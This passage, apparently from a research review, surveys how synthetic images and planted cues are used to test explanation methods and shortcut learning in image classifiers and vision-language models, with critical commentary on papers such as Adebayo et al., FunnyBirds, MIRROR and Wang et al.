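Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted cues can make an explanation method look better than it is, and simple drawn images are an extreme case. If each image is a black canvas with one white star, a tool that only marked bright pixels would pass any test in which the star was the right answer. A better test draws the cue no brighter or sharper than its surroundings and also includes a second network that ignores the cue, as Yang and Kim's test did.

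### Cues that the user does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who, unlike the researchers in the tests above, did not know where to look. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a model used a cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85 per cent of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every cue.

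They compared maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. When spurious models were given tagged hand X-rays, maps from the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But normal models' maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so a user could easily blame the tag when the model ignored it. No map method reliably revealed the blur. TCAV found the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, with fewer false alarms, but it also missed the blur.

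Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a cue when the user has only images without it. Their similarity scores support this only weakly, because on untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave rather different maps for spurious and normal models (similarities of 0.35 to 0.39). But a user could not tell from a difference alone what was wrong, and two normal models might differ as much.

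Their experiment with 200 people is more convincing. The participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants not warned about possible cues gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of three explanation methods and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them slightly more doubtful, but they did not reject the model. Among the participants who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

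*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanation tools may detect unknown cues. It also proposes a measure that can compare explanation tools of any type.

### Importance measured part by part

Newer benchmarks often measure how much each part of an image matters, so the correct answer includes more than whether the model uses the cue. FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts. The importance of a part is the model's output for the whole bird minus its output with that part removed. Some training images also lack parts, so a bird without wings is not a new kind of image for the model.

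Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned these birds into silhouettes and tested six explanation methods on a ResNet-50. The average similarity between the methods' maps and the measured importance was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide patches of the image and record the effect, separated the bird from the background well but weighted the bird's parts incorrectly.

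These low scores may exaggerate the failure. The benchmark gives every pixel of a part the same importance. If the comparison runs pixel by pixel, as the published formula implies, a map that spreads all its weight evenly over one fifth of the right part's pixels scores only 0.2. Removing one part at a time, like other suppression tests, can also underestimate a cue's importance when another part duplicates it.

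Removing parts of an image does not help when the label depends on something missing. *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B* (Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke, 2025) contains three classes of images, each defined by which shape is missing (a circle, a square or a triangle). An attribution map can highlight the shapes that are present but not the missing one, which has no pixels. The dataset includes a trained classifier so that researchers can test their tools on the same model.

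Another approach is to strengthen a cue gradually and check whether the tool's output changes accordingly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in a growing share of training images. As the share grew, the model made more mistakes on images with the patch, and more of the pixels the tool ranked as most important fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block at a series of rates from 0 to 100 per cent and examined the tools' scores for the real concepts in the photographs, which should fall as the model relies more on the block. The correlation between TCAV's scores and the model's measured reliance was −0.42 on one photograph collection and 0.27 on another.

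TCAV had done much better with Yang and Kim's dogs, perhaps because Yang and Kim used it to test for the planted cue itself. That would fit Adebayo and colleagues' results, in which TCAV worked only when the cue was visible and the user already suspected it.

### Checking a whole pipeline with planted and absent signals

Errors can also arise before anyone runs an explanation tool, for instance if test images leak into the training set or the code mixes up the labels. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) checked for such errors in a system that classifies chest X-rays, locates each finding with Grad-CAM and writes a report. They generated 1,400 images that resembled chest X-rays, with 14 possible labels. The program drew a visible blob for seven labels, chosen in advance, and added no visible sign for the other seven.

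A sound pipeline should learn the labels with a blob and stay near chance on the rest. On 350 held-out images, the mean AUROC was 0.917 for labels with a blob (lowest 0.866) and 0.533 for those without (highest 0.620).

Labels without a planted signal are as useful as labels with one. High scores on the labels with blobs show that the classifier can learn and that the scoring code detects it. A leak would also raise the scores for labels without a blob, so a test with only planted signals could not reveal it.

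Nagarajan and Venkatapathy attribute the small excess over 0.5 to the size of the test set. That explains the excess for individual labels better than the excess in their average. If, for example, a fifth of the images had each label and the labels were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.039 for one label but only 0.015 for the mean of seven. A mean of 0.533 would be more than two standard deviations above 0.5. A slight correlation between labels could cause this, because a blob for one label would help to predict another. Generating several thousand more test images would show whether the excess is real.

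The check covered the classifier and its scores but not the heat maps. The same images could test the heat maps too, because the program determines where each blob goes. Researchers would first erase the blob to confirm that the classifier's answer depends on it, then compare the location Grad-CAM gives with the blob's true location.

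## How far the results carry over to photographs and pretrained models

A drawn image, such as a star on a black canvas, has only a few properties, and in the best-known experiment one of them matched the label every time. A photograph has far more properties. Many of them predict the label slightly, and some predict each other. Results on drawn shapes may therefore not hold for networks trained on photographs. A network that can classify every training image from one cue need not learn any others, but in ordinary photographs each cue sometimes fails, and those exceptions might be enough to stop the network from relying on it alone.

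Results from drawn shapes carry over only partly to photographs. Networks trained on photographs also use easy cues, and do so more as the cues become more reliable or more conspicuous. But the size of the effect varies so much between kinds of image that a figure from drawn shapes cannot replace a measurement on photographs. Pretrained models are harder to test because they already have biases from their earlier training, which the generator does not control.

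### Birds on real backgrounds

After their experiments with circles and squares, Hermann and colleagues turned to photographs, using Waterbirds, the test set in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. A program makes its pictures by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. The program records the bird and the background, as a generator would, but everything else about the picture comes from the photographs.

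The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on 1,200 images. The bird indicated the correct label 99 per cent of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more reliable, accuracy rose sharply on new images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they disagreed. The accuracy of the best possible classifier for these reliabilities changed far less. Photographs of celebrities gave a similar result, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the cue, although a smile may have influenced the people who judged the faces.

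The comparison with the best possible classifier is a little unfair, because that classifier is given the kind of bird, while the network has to recognise it from pixels after training on only 1,200 images. If the network recognises birds poorly, the background may be the more reliable cue for it, as texture probably was for Park and colleagues' networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. Hermann and colleagues would call this a difference in availability.

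In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues again kept the bird's reliability at 99 per cent and varied the background's, but they also changed how conspicuous the background was. They enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise, and trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Every change led the networks to classify more of the conflict images by the bird. Enlarging a bird also makes its details easier to see, but the other changes left the bird untouched, so the background's visibility must matter by itself. Similarly, the drawn circles had more influence when they covered a larger area.

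The same changes affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Hermann and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a new final layer. They concluded that pretraining helped, but the two networks also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

### One correlation in three kinds of image

Müller and Berens used handwritten digits and retinal scans as well as the chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the cue. In all three sets, the cue matched the label 95 per cent of the time in training. In the retinal scans, the label was the presence of small deposits called drusen, and the cue was a filter that imitated scanner noise. The table gives an ordinary network's AUROC in per cent, where 50 is chance.

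| Images | Cue | Cue unrelated to label | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | line thickness | 95 | 88 |
| Chest X-rays | patient's sex | 79 | 46 |
| Retinal scans | added filter | 92 | 74 |

Reversing the correlation lowered performance by 7 points on the digits and 33 points on the X-rays, so a researcher who had tested only the digits would have concluded that such a correlation does modest harm.

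The likely reason is that the disease was harder to recognise than the digits. Müller and Berens used the numbers that each network had computed for its main task to predict the digit group correctly for 87 per cent of the test images, but the disease for only 68 per cent of the X-rays. They could predict the patient's sex from the same numbers for 85 per cent of the X-rays, so the network represented this cue better than the disease it was meant to detect.

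The network could still learn the disease. When the researchers repeated the rare combinations during training, its AUROC rose from 79 to 88 on the balanced test and from 46 to 84 on the reversed one. The comparison between datasets is imperfect because they used a much smaller convolutional network for the digits than for the medical images.

### Squares and noise in medical images

Planting a cue in real images tests the objection about partial correlations more directly. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, a ResNet-18 learned to detect collapsed lungs from about 2,900 chest X-rays, or malignant lesions from about 1,100 skin images. The researchers added faint noise or a small square and varied how strongly this cue correlated with the disease. In the test images, the cue was equally common in both classes.

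The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the share of diseased cases the network found when the cue matched the training pattern and the share it found when the cue did not. A gap of 100 means the network found every diseased case with the cue and none without it.

| Correlation in training | Chest: noise | Chest: fixed square | Chest: moving square | Skin: noise | Skin: fixed square | Skin: moving square |
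|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue in training | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 44.5 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 18.6 |
| 85% | 74.5 | 73.5 | 42.3 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 29.4 |
| 95% | 93.9 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 95.9 | 86.1 | 70.3 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 77.7 | 84.4 |

An imperfect correlation can still do serious harm. With a fixed square in the X-rays, a 75 per cent correlation produced a gap of 39 points, compared with 2 points for a network trained without the square.

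The figures for noise are harder to interpret. A network trained on clean skin images had a gap of 41 points when tested with noise, although it could not have learned to use noise as a cue. The noise probably hides fine texture that helps to identify the disease. The gap was smaller for networks trained at correlations of 75 and 85 per cent, perhaps because training on noisy images had made noise less disruptive. The squares barely affected networks trained on clean images, so the results for squares are better evidence that a network relies on the planted cue. A researcher who plants a cue should also test a network trained without it, to measure how much damage the cue does by itself.

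### Changing the view in a chest X-ray

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) studied the direction of the beam, which, unlike an artificially added square, is part of every chest X-ray. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while patients who are too ill to stand are often X-rayed from front to back. The researchers selected images from an existing collection to make ten training sets, in which fluid around the lungs was linked more and more strongly to the back-to-front view. They trained a separate set of classifiers on each.

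They then used an AI image editor to redraw test images as if the beam had come from the other direction. This is a paired test that uses a learned editor instead of the drawing program. The share of diagnoses that changed with the view rose from 11 per cent when the link was weakest to 47 per cent when it was strongest. Random flips, small shifts and colour changes produced no such rise. AUROC on the unedited images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

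The data from Xing and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the edits detect a shortcut that ordinary accuracy measures miss. In the most biased training set, 81 per cent of back-to-front images showed fluid, compared with 0.6 per cent of front-to-back ones. On test images with the same proportions, the view alone would give an AUROC of 0.96. The actual scores were much lower, which implies that the test images did not have the full training correlation. A shortcut lowers the score on such images, so a developer would notice the drop but would need something like the edited images to find its cause.

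The editor is also less precise than a drawing program. After it changed the view, a separate classifier agreed with the original label for fluid in only about 73 per cent of the images. That classifier makes mistakes too, but the editor may sometimes have added or removed fluid, which would justify a changed diagnosis. Such errors should be about equally common at every level, so they are a better explanation for part of the initial 11 per cent than for the rise.

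In a second experiment, at three of the levels, Xing and colleagues tested a remedy by adding copies of the training images with the view changed. To avoid using an editor to evaluate its own output, they made these copies with a different version of the editor from the one used for testing.

| Bias level | Fluid, front-to-back images | Fluid, back-to-front images | Changed diagnoses, ordinary training | Changed diagnoses, with edited copies | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, with edited copies |
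|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9.9% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 8.5% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 81.0% | 59.3% | 11.5% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

View and disease are still linked at the level the paper calls unbiased, because fluid is almost twice as common in one view as in the other. At the strongest level, the share of changed diagnoses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the five training runs, which may be why it was 59 per cent here and 47 per cent in the first experiment.

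The edited copies almost removed the network's dependence on view, but AUROC hardly improved, so the network evidently did not learn to recognise fluid much better. The most biased training set has only 31 front-to-back images with fluid, so the network had few real examples to learn from.

### What the generator does not control in a pretrained model

A network trained from random weights has seen only the generator's images, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from a vast number of photographs, and often from text. For a pretrained model, the generator controls only the images used for fine-tuning or placed in a prompt, so its joint table no longer lists everything that could connect a cue with an answer. If the model prefers shape to colour, the preference may come from the generated images or from earlier training, which outsiders can rarely inspect. It therefore mattered that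 Janizek and colleagues measured how each planted feature affected their fine-tuned models.

A pretrained model may also process drawings and photographs differently. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of image to the same vision-language models, which are multimodal, like the model that Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned. They asked the models to name an object, describe its position relative to another, or locate it within the picture. The objects in each drawing were one or two coloured shapes.

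Salazar and colleagues traced how the visual information reached the answer by running the model on two images with the same question. They copied the internal values for the question's words from the first run into the second. If the answer switched to the one for the first image, the model had moved the visual information into those values before answering. Otherwise, it was reading the information directly from the image. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about four billion weights.

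| Task | Accuracy, drawings | Accuracy, photographs | Answers that followed the copied words, drawings | Answers that followed the copied words, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 100% | 97.9% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relate two objects | 100% | 85.1% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locate an object | 100% | 55.7% | 0% | 89.9% |

For two of the three tasks, the drawings correctly showed how the model works on photographs. They were misleading for the third, where the model located a drawn shape by using the image directly but located a photographed object through the words of the question, and much less accurately.

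Salazar and colleagues suggest that because photographs contain other objects, the model may first have to find the one the question is about. Another difference is that the photographic pairs for this task were mirror images, while the drawn pairs showed a shape in different places. Researchers could test the suggestion by using a generator to add distracting shapes one at a time until the model changed how it solved the task.

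### Separating poor vision from strong expectations

A vision-language model shown an image of a peacock with three legs may answer that two are visible. That wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model was unable to count the legs or relied on what it had learned about peacocks instead of the image.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish errors caused by a failure to see the image correctly from errors caused by expectations learned in training. They added solved examples to the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". A few examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they are unlikely to teach it a new visual skill. If they correct the error, the model could probably already see the legs.

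The tests covered the number of an animal's legs, its colour, the shape of a road sign, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. The set contained 650 images that fitted expectations and 510 that contradicted them. Wang and colleagues made both groups with an AI image generator, so that signs of artificial origin would not distinguish them. An image could enter the set only if two people who did not know the intended answer both gave it.

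With 16 examples in the prompt, the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion weights, improved by 27.2 percentage points on the images that contradicted expectations and by 2.9 points on the others. A version with 32 billion weights gained 15.1 points on the first group and lost 1.6 on the second. Across five families of models of roughly that size, accuracy on the two groups combined rose by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

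Wang and colleagues argue that if the examples had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have improved equally on expected and unexpected images. That argument is not decisive, because accuracy on the expected images was already close to its maximum. The prompts also mixed both kinds of image, so a model could have learned that the usual answer is often wrong. Accuracy in counting the legs of normal animals did fall, by 6.3 points for the largest model. But avoiding the usual answer is not enough to score well on a three-legged peacock, because the model still has to give the right number.

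A separate experiment supports their account without using any examples. The researchers identified the parts of the model's image representation that corresponded to "peacock" and blocked them while the model answered. This raised the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy by 14.2 points on leg counts and 15.0 points on colours. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less on all five tasks.

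Wang and colleagues then tested the model on 450 images of 8 to 16 simple drawn shapes, with 50 images for each number. Nobody expects a particular number of shapes, so a wrong count is more likely to come from poor counting than from expectation. Examples in the prompt did not reliably help, and they lowered accuracy for some numbers, such as 10 and 15. The model therefore appears to be better at counting small numbers of legs than its first answers suggest, but weak at counting larger groups.

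If a model improves when given examples, that is better evidence about what it can see than if it fails to improve, because a model that fails may simply be unable to learn from examples in a prompt. Smaller models gained less from the examples, and their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the answers, which suggests that they made little use of those answers.

### Predicting which feature wins in text

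A 2026 experiment with text suggests that which features a pretrained model learns to use may be regular enough to predict. A language model was fine-tuned on short passages in which two features always occurred together. For instance, when all the code passages were in Spanish and all the ordinary prose was in English, the model sorted new passages by language instead of by whether they contained code. The experiment compared 37 features in 1,326 such tests and gave each feature a single strength score. The scores correctly predicted which feature the model would use in 92.4 per cent of pairs not used to calculate them.

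Features that matter for AI safety, such as lying and flattery, were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn a feature of style that happened to accompany the lies in its training data. The author gives the overall account about an 80 per cent chance of being right and thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. AI systems wrote the passages and much of the code, and the author's main concern is how the passages were produced.

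### What people learn from the same images

Calling shape the intended feature and another feature a shortcut reflects what people notice. If people and networks differ in what they can detect or learn, a network may use a feature that a person would never consider. The network would then seem to have failed to recognize the object, even though it had learned a rule that works.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, trained people and convolutional networks on the same generated objects. Each object consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments and belonged to one of five categories. Both its overall shape and a second feature indicated the category. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was a patch of a certain colour in a certain place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole object. Some test images included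 both features, some put them in conflict and some contained only one.

In half of these experiments, both features were always reliable. In the others, a fifth of the training images had no meaningful shape, so the second feature was more reliable. People still relied on shape and overlooked the predictive patch or segment, even though it was clearly visible. When the second feature was the colour of the whole object, some people used the colour and others used the shape, but they generally did not learn both.

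The networks often used the second feature, and did so more when it was more predictive. Pretraining that favoured shape did not prevent this, even with the convolutional layers frozen, so those layers must still have passed on information about the other features.

In follow-up experiments, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue or told participants what type of feature to look for. People still failed to learn the categories from local features, so competition from shape does not fully explain what they missed. A person who looks through a dataset's images may therefore not notice a cue that a network can learn easily. Dataset designers can check for such cues more dependably with measurements and deliberately limited models.

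Malhotra and colleagues conclude that people prefer shape because of the limits of human vision and thought, while a network's preferences follow the statistics of its training images. The claim about people is harder to establish, because they have a lifetime of experience with objects and a short experiment may not change their habits. The results show that the preference for shape is hard to change, but they cannot fully separate the effect of a built-in limit from that of long practice.

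Other comparisons have found more agreement between people and networks. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, reported that networks trained on photographs matched human judgements of shape on several standard sets of images. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* (2021), however, found that a model made to predict such judgements did better than pretrained recognition networks on newly generated shapes. Neither result contradicts Malhotra and colleagues, because a network can represent shape much as people do and still classify objects by something else.

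### What a pass or a failure justifies

If a network fails a test on drawn images, its design and training allow it to adopt the shortcut. That is a good reason to look for the same cue in the photographs it will classify, and to add it to some of them at a realistic strength. The failure does not predict how much the cue will reduce accuracy on photographs. If the correlation in the drawn images was perfect, the failure also does not show whether a few counterexamples would have solved the problem, as they did for most of the factors that Eulig and colleagues tested.

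Passing a synthetic test supports a weaker conclusion than failing one. A pass rules out heavy reliance on one cue, drawn in one way and predicting the label with one level of reliability. A network that doesn't rely heavily on line thickness in handwritten digits may still depend on a patient's sex in X-rays, because a cue helps more when the intended feature is hard to recognise.

Researchers can make a pass more informative by matching the difficulty of the two tasks. They would first train the network on drawings and on photographs in which the cue carries no information, and compare its accuracy. If it recognises 99 per cent of the drawn shapes but only 75 per cent of the photographed objects, the drawn task is too easy to be a fair test. Smaller shapes, cluttered backgrounds or more varied outlines could bring its difficulty closer to that of the photographs.

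With a pretrained model, researchers also need to check that it processes drawings the same way as photographs. The perfect scores for locating a drawn shape came from a process that the model hardly used on photographs, where it was right only 56 per cent of the time. If a model fails, researchers need a second test to find the cause. If a few examples in the prompt correct the failure, the model probably had the ability and was following an expectation. If the errors remain on plain drawings that raise no expectation, and the model can learn from examples in other tasks, weak vision is the more likely cause.
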